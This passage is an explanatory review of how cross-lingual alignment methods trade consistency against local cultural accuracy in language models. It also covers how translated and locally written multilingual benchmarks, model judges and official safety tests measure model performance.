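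The exponent can differ between languages, which determines which language's answers shift more toward the other's. Liu and colleagues tested this on academic questions in English and Swahili. When the Swahili answers were pulled strongly toward the English ones, and the English answers only weakly toward the Swahili ones, accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and held steady in English. The opposite setting lowered English accuracy by 11.7 points and raised Swahili accuracy by only 0.2. English is clearly the better guide to academic questions, but a developer might want the reverse weighting for questions about Swahili-speaking places. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences, though they tested only questions with one right answer.

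### Scoring the gain and the loss together

Han and colleagues describe each alignment method with two numbers. Let *U* be a model's accuracy on universal questions and *L* its accuracy on local ones. Then

$$\text{Transfer} = U_{\text{aligned}} - U_{\text{original}}, \qquad \text{Localization} = L_{\text{aligned}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

The paper plots transfer on the vertical axis and localization on the horizontal one. A method in the top right improves the model's answers to both universal and local questions. One in the top left improves universal answers but makes local ones worse, which the paper calls cultural erasure.

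The universal questions came from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects with about 14,000 questions per language. For the local questions, Han and colleagues adapted the multiple-choice version of BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge. They used Google's Gemini to remove the country's name from each question, so that the model being tested had to infer the country from the language. The adapted test has about 18,000 to 21,000 questions in each of six languages: Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

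Each language stood for one country, such as Spain for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic. An Arabic answer that is right for Egypt but not for Algeria therefore counts as wrong. The localization score measures how well a model follows these pairings, so it is a good guide to what users want in Greek but a poor one in Arabic.

### Four ways to align one model

The model was the pre-trained version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, before any instruction tuning. Han and colleagues applied four methods to it separately:

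1. Multilingual instruction tuning (MIST) trains the model on the same requests and responses in English and the six other languages. The method has no explicit alignment step, but the translations expose the model to the same content in each language.
2. Middle-layer alignment (MidAlign) alternates between this training and a second task, which brings the representations of a sentence and its translation closer together at layer 24 of 48.
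3. Cross-lingual optimization (CLO) uses each response in two languages. For a Greek question, it makes the Greek response more probable relative to the English one, and for an English question it does the reverse. Ordinary training on the non-English responses gets equal weight.
4. English steering leaves the parameters alone. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's representations of questions in English and in another language. They added twice this difference at layer 20 while the model was answering.

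MidAlign's second task shows most directly what alignment means. It minimizes this loss, a number that is lower when the model does better:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_s, h_t))}{\sum_{b \in B} \exp(\cos(h_s, h_b))}$$

*h*<sub>s</sub> is the representation of a sentence, averaged over its tokens, and *h*<sub>t</sub> is the representation of its translation. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *B* is the batch of sentences that the model processes together, including the translation. The fraction is large when the sentence is closer to its translation than to the other sentences in the batch, and the negative logarithm turns a large fraction into a small loss.

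Suppose a Greek sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with its English translation and 0.3 with each of two unrelated English sentences. The fraction is 0.45 and the loss is 0.79. If training raises the first cosine to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.64. The task applies the same loss to all translated sentences, including those whose implications depend on the country.

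The table shows average accuracy across the six languages, in per cent, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Method | Universal questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| English steering | 59.1 (+0.3) | 47.0 (−0.6) |
| MIST | 59.7 (+0.9) | 46.9 (−0.7) |
| CLO | 60.8 (+1.9) | 44.3 (−3.4) |
| MidAlign | 61.2 (+2.3) | 45.0 (−2.7) |

All four methods are in the top left of the plot. The three that involved training lowered local accuracy in every language, though by very different amounts. With CLO, accuracy fell by 7.2 points in Arabic and 0.7 in Chinese, and with MidAlign it fell by 6.1 in Greek and 0.2 in Spanish. The models also became more likely to choose an American or British answer when the options included one.

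However, better transfer didn't always come with a larger loss on local questions. MidAlign gained more than CLO on universal questions and lost less on local ones. The comparison between methods is also imperfect, because Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for CLO and MidAlign than for MIST. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and large steps can erase some of what a model has learned, whatever the purpose of the training. Running MIST at the higher rate would show how much of the extra loss comes from alignment itself.

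### Steering at layers 20 and 28

If aligned models do worse on local questions, they may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped using it. Han and colleagues investigated this with the steering method that Veselovsky and colleagues used to make answers more local. They computed a localizing vector from 100 BLEnD questions, each with and without the country's name, and added it as the model answered.

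The effect of the localizing vector depended heavily on the layer where it was added. In the MIST model, adding it at layer 20 raised local accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1%, while adding it at layer 28 raised it to 54.5% without reducing accuracy on universal questions. English steering worked best at layer 20, where the English and localizing vectors point along similar lines and so interfere with each other. Around layer 28 the vectors are almost at right angles, so pushing the representation along one hardly moves it along the other.

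Han and colleagues therefore combined the two in what they call surgical steering, adding the English vector at layer 20 and the localizing vector at layer 28.

| Model | Universal questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9 → 59.4 | 47.6 → 55.4 |
| MIST | 59.7 → 60.1 | 46.9 → 54.4 |
| CLO | 60.8 → 61.0 | 44.3 → 50.9 |

Steering raised the original model's score on local questions by 7.8 points, more than twice the 3.4 points lost under CLO. The original model's failure to treat language as a clue to the country was therefore a bigger problem than the damage from alignment. Steering also lifted the CLO model above the original's unsteered score, but the gap between the two models grew to 4.5 points, so steering didn't undo the effect of CLO.

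Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses some cultural knowledge and irretrievably destroys some. The suppression is well supported, but the destruction is harder to establish this way, since knowledge that one vector fails to recover might be recovered by other means, such as naming the country in the question.

Han and colleagues derived the localizing vector from the same benchmark they tested it on, so steering may not work as well elsewhere. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) used vectors that represented a language rather than the presence of cultural context, and improved accuracy by at most 1.5 points for any locale. Some settings made the answers worse. Steering can also make models less accurate on universal knowledge. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), steering models towards the values of particular countries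 lowered a Gemma model's accuracy on 1,000 Global MMLU questions from 60.8% to 53.0% and a Qwen model's from 73.4% to 70.4%, while a Llama model's stayed about the same.

### Large gains in consistency and few losses

Qi and colleagues compared four families of methods on three smaller instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They trained the models on universal questions covering simple facts, academic subjects and common sense. The table gives the range of changes, in percentage points, in RankC, which measures how closely a model's rankings of possible answers agree between two languages. The last column gives the change in accuracy on GeoMLAMA, a test of local facts.

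| Method | What it does | RankC | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLINE | Shifts representations towards English while the model answers | −15.7 to +0.1 | Lower in every case, by up to 14.6 |
| EN-Align | Trains the model to prefer a translation of its English answer | −7.9 to +21.0 | −0.9 to +2.0 |
| CALM | Trains the model to prefer its most common answer across languages | 0 to +2.4 | Not tested |
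| DCO | Trains the model to rank answers alike in each language | +6.2 to +20.4 | Mixed, including a fall of 2.6 |

Only DCO raised consistency substantially in every combination of model and dataset, and it usually raised accuracy too. CALM was held back by its reliance on the answer most languages agreed on, which was correct only 39% to 60% of the time. INCLINE's results were erratic. In one test, it raised Aya's consistency by 26.5 points and cut its accuracy by 27.2 points, because the model had started choosing the same option letter almost every time.

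GeoMLAMA has 125 items, such as what time of day people normally shower (the Chinese answer is the evening). As in Han and colleagues' test, the questions didn't name a country. Neither EN-Align nor DCO systematically lowered accuracy. For Qwen2.5 trained on simple facts, Qi and colleagues also looked separately at questions whose right answers differ between languages. The worst result was a fall of 1.5 points in Chinese, from 56%. In Persian, EN-Align raised accuracy by 4.2 points from 16%, but with only 60 such questions, that is a change of two or three answers, and accuracy that low has little room to fall.

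The training also did little to make answers to local questions more consistent. DCO changed RankC on GeoMLAMA by between −0.7 and +4.0 points, compared with gains of 6 to 20 points on the kind of question used in training. The gains didn't carry over well to other universal questions either, as models trained on simple facts were scarcely more consistent on academic ones. Local knowledge may therefore have survived largely because the training had little effect beyond the kind of question it used. A developer who wants consistency on every subject would need much broader training data, which might do more harm to local knowledge.

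Results were worse on open-ended questions. Qi and colleagues tested their DCO-trained models on BLEnD questions without answer options or country names. Accuracy in languages other than English fell in most of the nine combinations of model and training data. Most of these changes were well under a point, but Gemma lost 4.3 points after training on common-sense questions. Answers in different languages also became most alike in this combination, according to BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. This fits a trade-off between consistency across languages and local accuracy, but a single case is weak evidence for one.

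### Are the two kinds of question separate inside the model?

Qi and colleagues suggest that models represent universal and local questions differently, so training on one kind has little effect on the other. To test this, they divided the GeoMLAMA questions into those with the same answer in English and another language and those with different answers. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, to tell the two groups apart. For each question, the probe received the last-token representations of the English version and its translation.

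The probe separated the groups clearly, but so did a probe that used only the words of the questions and no model representations. The groups may differ in the names they contain, the templates they follow or how translators handled them, and a model's representations would reflect those differences even if they did not encode which facts are local. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this.

Whether a question is labeled local also depends on the languages compared. Of the 125 questions, 100 have different answers in English and Chinese, but only 60 do in English and Persian, so at least 40 count as local for Chinese and universal for Persian. A question about showering isn't local in itself, so the probe can't have found a single feature that distinguishes local questions from universal ones.

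Even real separation between representations wouldn't guarantee that local answers are protected, because two questions with distinct representations can still depend on the same parameters in later layers. Han and colleagues found that languages overlapped in the middle layers when the model processed academic questions but stayed apart for BLEnD questions, even after alignment. Accuracy on BLEnD still fell. A stronger test would alter the part of the representation that the probe relies on and check whether consistency training then harms local answers more.

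### Why the studies disagree

The training data is probably part of the explanation. Han and colleagues used chatbot conversations machine-translated from English. Someone who asks in English about school lunches or public holidays may well get an answer that fits the United States, and a model trained on the translation learns to give that answer in Greek. Qi and colleagues used short questions with one right answer everywhere, which contain much less country-specific material.

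The methods also differ. CLO and MidAlign change which language the model replies in and how it represents whole sentences, while DCO changes only how the model ranks answers to particular questions and includes a term that keeps it close to the original model. The most similar methods across the studies are English steering and INCLINE. Both push representations towards English while the model is answering, and both lowered local accuracy. Qi and colleagues attribute INCLINE's losses to its general instability, since it also damaged universal answers, but English steering lowered accuracy only on local ones.

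The starting points also matter. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models in every family they tested, including three sizes of Gemma 3, more likely to give American answers. Han and colleagues began with a model that hadn't been instruction-tuned, so their results include any accuracy lost at that stage. In the other study, any such loss had already happened before the models' accuracy was first measured.

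Finally, the tests aren't equally good at detecting a loss. The wrong options in multiple-choice BLEnD come from other countries, so a model that drifts towards American habits will often have an American answer to choose. With about 20,000 questions per language, even a small drift is detectable. On GeoMLAMA, a loss as large as CLO's would amount to about four questions out of 125, so "no systematic loss" on that test doesn't rule out a loss of the size Han and colleagues reported.

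### Larger and newer models

The largest model in either study has 12 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used models of only up to 14 billion. No comparable experiment exists for the leading commercial models, which outside researchers can't retrain in this way. Evidence about the effect of model size comes from studies that compared finished models, and it is mixed.

*ATLAS* (2025) found that larger models transfer more between languages during training, and that languages which interfere with each other in small models do so much less in large ones. This could let a model hold both kinds of knowledge, but it could also spread American answers to other languages. Among the open models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested, from 4 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones gave American answers more often, both before and after instruction tuning.

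Veselovsky and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better at inferring the country from the language. The two results are compatible, because their test made each model choose between an American option and a local one. A large model might pick the local answer when it has to choose and still mention the American one when it doesn't.

Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, often in English. *x1* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer reasoning in English didn't necessarily help with cultural questions, which may depend more on recalling facts than on reasoning. Giving a model more time to reason is therefore an unreliable substitute for local knowledge.

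### Is the trade-off a law?

Consistency and local accuracy inevitably conflict when a question's answer depends on a place that the question doesn't name. If training forces the model to answer such a question identically in Greek and Korean, the answer will be wrong in at least one of those languages. Training only on questions that have the same answer everywhere doesn't force this error. Any harm it does to local answers is a side effect, which a better method might avoid.

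Consistency training can even improve local answers if the questions name the country, because the right answer about Spain is the same in Spanish and English. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on cultural questions this way. The model answered each question several times in English and in the local language. The researchers treated the language with the more uniform answers as more reliable and trained the model to give a translation of its most typical answer in the other language. Either language could therefore be the reference, with no preference for English.

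Average accuracy on English BLEnD questions that named the country rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. For questions about Spain, it rose by about nine points in both English and Spanish. But the average in local languages barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%, because gains in some languages cancelled losses in others. Accuracy fell by about three points each in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese. Soegeng and colleagues attribute these losses to scarce data, since the three languages made up less than 1% of the cultural training examples. The fall in Chinese, from 60.1% to 55.7%, is harder to explain that way. The improvement in local knowledge in English also came with some loss of universal knowledge, as accuracy on Global MMLU fell by 1.4 points.

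Surgical steering made the original Gemma better at both kinds of question, which is further evidence that the trade-off is more a common result of particular methods and data than a fixed property of multilingual models. The trade-off is still a practical problem, because translated English conversations are among the cheapest and most common materials for training a multilingual chatbot.

Liu and colleagues have already applied DCO to the pre-trained Gemma 3 12B, the same model that Han and colleagues used. Accuracy on academic questions in languages other than English rose by 2.5 points, about as much as with MidAlign. Nobody has reported how the DCO version does on BLEnD questions without country names, and this fairly simple test would help settle the matter. If accuracy on those questions falls by about three points, the trade-off probably extends well beyond CLO and MidAlign. If it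 doesn't fall, the next step is to train the model with each of the three methods on both the translated conversations and the universal questions, at the same learning rate, to find out whether the method or the data causes the harm.

A further version of the experiment could add local questions to the training data, each with the right answer for a named country, and apply the consistency objective only to the universal questions. If local accuracy still fell whenever consistency on universal questions rose, across several model sizes, the case for calling the trade-off a law would be much stronger.

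## Translated tests and locally written tests

To compare a model's performance across languages, researchers can translate one test into each language or have people in each place write their own. A translated test has the same items everywhere, so a model that scores lower in Greek than in English probably works less well in Greek. But the questions keep the assumptions of the place where they were first written. A locally written test suits its own setting, but a score of 70% on a Greek exam and 80% on a Korean one may only mean that the Korean exam was easier.

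Translated tests favor language neutrality because translators usually keep the original answer key, so a model loses marks if it adapts an answer to the local setting. Local writers supply their own answers, which favors cultural awareness, but their tests don't reward consistency across languages because no question appears in more than one.

Manea and Libovický reviewed 33 models and 23 benchmarks. They report that about two-thirds of the benchmarks mainly measure neutrality, using methods based on translation. That figure is a better guide to what the benchmarks measure than to how they were built, since the survey's overview lists only 10 of the 23 as having the same texts in every language. Interest in testing cultural awareness has grown since 2024, but they found no benchmark that pairs translated texts with different images for each region. Such a benchmark would show whether a model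 adapts when only the setting changes.

### XNLI and its image version

*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) is one of the most widely used translated tests. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" implies "You can leave". Professional translators put 7,500 English pairs into 14 other languages, and the researchers reused the English labels for the translations.

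Nine of the ten sources for the sentences came from a collection of American texts. One Chinese item is about how Americans view the work of an independent counsel, a type of American prosecutor. A model can solve it without knowing much about the office, because the second sentence says Americans have no idea the person holds it. The American setting therefore does little harm on this test.

Copying the labels is risky if a translation changes the meaning. In one English pair, "standing" implied "upright", but the Chinese translation said "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". Such errors seem to be rare. When two bilingual annotators relabelled 100 pairs in each language, they matched the original labels 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. Conneau and colleagues preferred translation partly because people writing new sentences in each language might interpret the task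 differently. They acknowledge that their test can't capture cultural differences.

*IGLUE* (Bugliarello, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced XVNLI, an image version of the task in which a photograph replaces the first sentence. Its text comes from a similar English dataset and existing translations of it, not from XNLI. The photographs are the same in all five languages. Among the multilingual models tested without translating the questions back into English, UC² did best, scoring 76% in English and averaging 62% in the other four languages. Because the items match, the 14-point gap is good evidence that the model worked less well in those languages.

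### Pictures chosen by native speakers

A translated test that keeps the original photographs also keeps their cultural bias. Many image datasets take their categories from ImageNet, which is organized by English words. Of the 1,000 ImageNet categories that researchers use most, 147 are kinds of dog. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) introduces MaRVL, a test for which native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose both the concepts and the photographs.

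Five speakers of each language proposed concepts common in their culture, under shared headings such as musical instruments, and the researchers kept the most popular ones. Other speakers found photographs, and translators wrote captions that were true of some pairs of photographs and false of others. A model has to classify a caption as true or false of a given pair. About a fifth of the concepts, including Turkish oil wrestling and the South Indian pancake dosa, were missing from the English database that ImageNet uses. The test is only approximately local, though, since many of the people recruited for the project lived in North America or Western Europe.

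Models did much worse on MaRVL than on NLVR2, an English test with the same format. To find out why, Liu and colleagues translated in both directions. When they translated the Chinese part of MaRVL into English by hand, models still scored about 10 points lower than on NLVR2. When they translated 1,000 NLVR2 items into Chinese, models lost about 16 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the first loss to unfamiliar concepts and the second to the change of language. A purely translated test would not have measured the first loss. Other differences between the tests may account for some of the 10 points, though people answered 96% of a sample of MaRVL items correctly, so the captions weren't confusing. The models are now very old, but the same design would work with current ones.

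The kind of test also affects how models compare. UC² was trained on image captions translated into several languages, including Mandarin. Bugliarello and colleagues found that it led the next-best multilingual model by 3.6 points on XVNLI but by only 1.3 on MaRVL. They suggest that translated captions did little to prepare it for culturally specific concepts. However, a smaller lead is partly to be expected because MaRVL leaves less room for models to differ, since guessing scores 50% on it and 33% on XVNLI.

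*Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches in XM3600, a test of image captioning. The researchers chose 100 photographs for each of 36 languages, mostly from places where people speak the language, and had people caption all 3,600 from scratch in every language. For a photograph of old cars in a museum, one Spanish caption mentions the number 42 and one Thai caption mentions convertibles, details that translations of the English captions would have lacked.

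XM3600 is still less local than it looks. Annotators first rated English captions to learn a common style, so the test can't show how Thai speakers, for example, would otherwise describe a picture. The photographs for Hindi could come from anywhere in the world, because the selection procedure had already assigned the suitable ones to Bengali and Telugu.

Scores on XM3600 are also hard to compare across languages. One model's captions scored 0.584 in English, 0.425 in Spanish and 0.197 in Hindi on a measure of how closely they matched human ones. Manea and Libovický point out that measures based on overlapping words have different scales in different languages. So these scores don't show that the model described pictures three times as well in English as in Hindi.

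### A translated test about one country

The source culture matters more when a test measures knowledge. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that many developers translate, has 57 subjects, including American history, accounting and law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) released an improved version in 42 languages and measured how much of the test depends on a particular culture. They had at least three people judge whether each of 50 English questions per subject required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect.

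Annotators judged by majority vote that 28% of the 2,850 questions required cultural or regional knowledge. The share ranged from 68% in the humanities to less than 4% in science and technology. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

Singh and colleagues call these questions culturally sensitive, but the right answers don't necessarily depend on locale. A question about American law has the same right answer in Athens as in Chicago, although the answer is more useful in Chicago. A high score on such questions shows that a model has learned a lot about one culture, not that it can adapt to several. This also complicates the finding by Han and colleagues that alignment improves answers to universal questions. They used Global MMLU for those questions, so some of the gain may be better recall of American facts in Greek.

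Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. The ranking on culturally sensitive questions averaged 5.7 rank changes per language from the overall ranking, compared with 3.4 for the remaining questions. But the remaining questions make up 72% of the sample, so they largely determine the overall ranking, and a ranking based on them could hardly differ much from it. More than half of the culturally sensitive questions also come from the humanities, so a model might move up because it is good at philosophy or history in general. The result is a good reason to report the two parts separately, but it is weaker evidence that cultural knowledge caused the changes.

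Poor translation can distort scores too. Human reviewers edited 36.9% of the translations they checked. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated questions than on human translations, probably because much of their Yoruba training text was itself machine-translated. Machine translation can therefore make a model look better at a low-resource language than it is.

### Local exams and local experts

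*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoided translation by collecting 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages, such as school exams, medical licensing exams and driving tests. GPT-4o answered about 77% of a large sample correctly. In Greek it averaged 71.3%, but only 54.1% on medical licensing questions.

Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the exams differ in subject and difficulty, so scores in different languages aren't exactly comparable. Comparisons within a language are safer. In every language with both kinds of history exam except Telugu, GPT-4o did better on general history than on the history of the region. Regional exams may go into more detail, but the pattern suggests that GPT-4o had a weakness in local knowledge that was separate from its command of the language.

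The scoring procedure can also create a gap. When Romanou and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-4o's answers from 50 tokens to 512, its average score rose by 3.1 points, but its Uzbek score rose by 17.2 and its Armenian score by 13.1. In the languages with the largest gains, the model often explained the context first, so the shorter limit cut it off before it gave its answer.

*MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reversed the usual direction of translation. Teams in eight Asian countries wrote questions about their own cultures in the local languages. Models then translated the questions into English, and people checked the translations. The benchmark has 27,000 questions in ten languages, and some questions use pictures or speech. A question about Mongolian customs has the same right answer in Mongolian and English, so here a model can show local knowledge while answering consistently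 across languages.

Their consistency measure is the share of language combinations in which a model gives the same answer:

$$C_s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{g_s(q)}{G_s(q)}$$

*Q* is the set of questions, and *s* is the number of languages compared at once. *G*<sub>s</sub>(*q*) is the number of ways to choose *s* of the languages in which question *q* is available, and *g*<sub>s</sub>(*q*) is the number of those combinations in which all the answers match. Suppose a model answers B to a question in three languages and C in a fourth. Three of the six language pairs match, so its score for pairs is 0.5, and its score for all four languages together is 0.

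On questions about Mongolian culture, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer in Mongolian and English 65.2% of the time, and all the open models did so less than 50% of the time. The measure also counts matching wrong answers, so Claude was right in both languages on at most 65.2% of the questions, and probably fewer. Consistency also fell as Zheng and colleagues compared more languages. On picture questions about Singapore, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in Chinese, Tamil and Malay each matched its English answers 55% to 64% of the time, but its answers in all four languages matched at most 45% of the time. These models are several releases old, so the figures illustrate the method better than they show how the best current systems perform.

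### How two models can swap places

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both models take a test translated into Greek, in which 70% of the questions are about no particular country and 30% are about the United States. They also take a test written in Greece, in which 40% of the questions are about no particular country and 60% are about Greece.

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
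|---|---|---|
| About no particular country | 85% | 82% |
| About the United States | 90% | 70% |
| About Greece | 50% | 75% |
| **Whole translated test** | **86.5%** | **78.4%** |
| **Whole Greek test** | **64.0%** | **77.8%** |

Model A leads by 8.1 points on the translated test and trails by 13.8 on the Greek one. Both totals are correct, but each depends on the mix of questions that the test's makers chose, so the first three rows are more informative than either total. A developer who saw only the translated test's results would choose model A for Greece, although it gets half the questions about Greece wrong.

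### A joint evaluation

A better test would include both kinds of question and score them differently. Its makers would first sort the questions by whether the right answer depends on the user's locale. Questions that name a place, such as "What is the emergency number in Spain?", would count as universal because their answers are the same for everyone.

For a pair of languages ℓ and ℓ′ and a pair of locales *c* and *c*′, the test would then have two scores:

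$$\text{Correct agreement} = \frac{1}{|Q_U|}\sum_{q \in Q_U} I\big(a(q,\ell,c) = a(q,\ell',c') = r(q)\big)$$

$$\text{Correct divergence} = \frac{1}{|Q_L|}\sum_{q \in Q_L} I\big(a(q,\ell,c) = r(q,c) \text{ and } a(q,\ell',c') = r(q,c')\big)$$

As before, *a* is the model's answer and *r* is the right answer. *Q*<sub>U</sub> is the set of universal questions, and *Q*<sub>L</sub> contains only questions whose right answers differ between the two locales. On the question about emergency numbers, a model earns credit for divergence if it gives "112" to a Spanish speaker in Madrid and "911" to an English speaker in Chicago, but not if it gives "911" to both. A model that always gave the American answer could score very well on agreement but would score 0 on divergence.

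Developers should report both scores, because a model that scores 90% and 30% has the same average as one that scores 60% on each. These scores are stricter than the accuracy figures Han and colleagues use to measure transfer and localization, since a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in both languages.

Two further checks would help explain a low divergence score. Researchers could ask each local question with and without stating the user's locale, as Veselovsky and colleagues did. They could also change the language but not the locale. An English speaker in Madrid needs the same emergency number, 112, as a Spanish speaker there, so the answers should agree.

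Much of the material already exists. Global MMLU has matched universal questions, LocQA has questions whose answers differ across 49 locales, and MMA-ASIA has local questions in both the local language and English.

### Who sorts the questions

Mislabeling questions as universal or local would undermine both scores. If 10% of the questions labeled universal were local, a model that answered every question correctly for the user's locale would score no more than about 90% on agreement. Training it to score higher would reward it for giving the same answer where the correct answers differ by locale.

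Existing benchmarks sort their questions fairly roughly. Romanou and colleagues labeled whole exams rather than individual questions, so ordinary arithmetic in a tax exam would count as regional. Singh and colleagues labeled individual questions, but by majority vote, so a question that two of five annotators thought depended on a culture went into the culturally neutral set. Annotators disagreed most about Moral Scenarios, the subject where sorting matters most. The annotators also worked from the English originals, so they couldn't notice when a translation had turned a universal question into a local one.

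Collecting answers would be more reliable than collecting opinions about the questions. People in each locale would answer independently, as they did for BLEnD, and a question would count as universal if they gave the same answer. Someone may not notice that a question about the school year is local, but can still say when the school year starts. This method costs more, and disputed questions, such as those about Crimea, belong in a separate group, where researchers can check whether a model reports the same facts to everyone.

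### When a model marks the answers

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but people mostly use chatbots to write open-ended answers. Researchers often have another model judge these, and its mistakes can look like differences between languages. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both English and Swahili. If the judge gets 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong answers backwards in English, the measured score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%. If both error rates are 20% in Swahili, the measured score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so the judge's errors alone create a nine-point gap.

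A judge's scores can also favor one culture's habits, and Jain and Chopra couldn't rule this out in their study of advice. The scores may also favor the judge's own writing. Singh and colleagues cite evidence of this as a reason for translating their questions with Google Translate rather than a language model.

Zheng and colleagues limited the judge's discretion by giving it the facts that each explanation should contain. Between 5% and 20% of the commercial models' correct answers had explanations that omitted or contradicted those facts, so this method can detect lucky guesses. But they required explanations in English to make the judgments more stable, so the results don't show whether the models could have explained their answers in Mongolian. Native speakers should therefore mark a sample of answers in every language, and researchers should report how often the judge agrees with them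 for each language, because a high average could hide poor agreement in one such as Swahili.

### What official testers do

Government institutes have begun to test models jointly in several languages, with a focus on safety. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one such exercise, joined by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The exercise, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) adds that the partners wanted to know whether test results change with the language.

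A translated test mostly measures neutrality, which is the right aim for some dangers. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whether someone asks in Korean or English, so a translated request is a fair test. Translation works less well for insults and stereotypes. A prompt about an American racial stereotype, translated into Tamil, may reveal little about how a model writes about caste in that language.

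Regional red-teaming can help fill that gap. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system behave badly, and local participants can draw on prejudices and taboos that a translator of English prompts might not think of. In November and December 2024, Singapore's IMDA, a government agency for digital technology and media, held a multilingual and multicultural red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region with the organization Humane Intelligence. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* describes it as the first in the world.

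The international network has since moved on to testing AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise Agentic Testing Evaluation Report* lists a common approach to multilingual safety testing as one of the aims. Official testers also have problems with model judges. When Korea and Singapore separately tested whether agents leak data, human reviewers confirmed the general direction of the results but disagreed with the model judges on some cases, according to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*.
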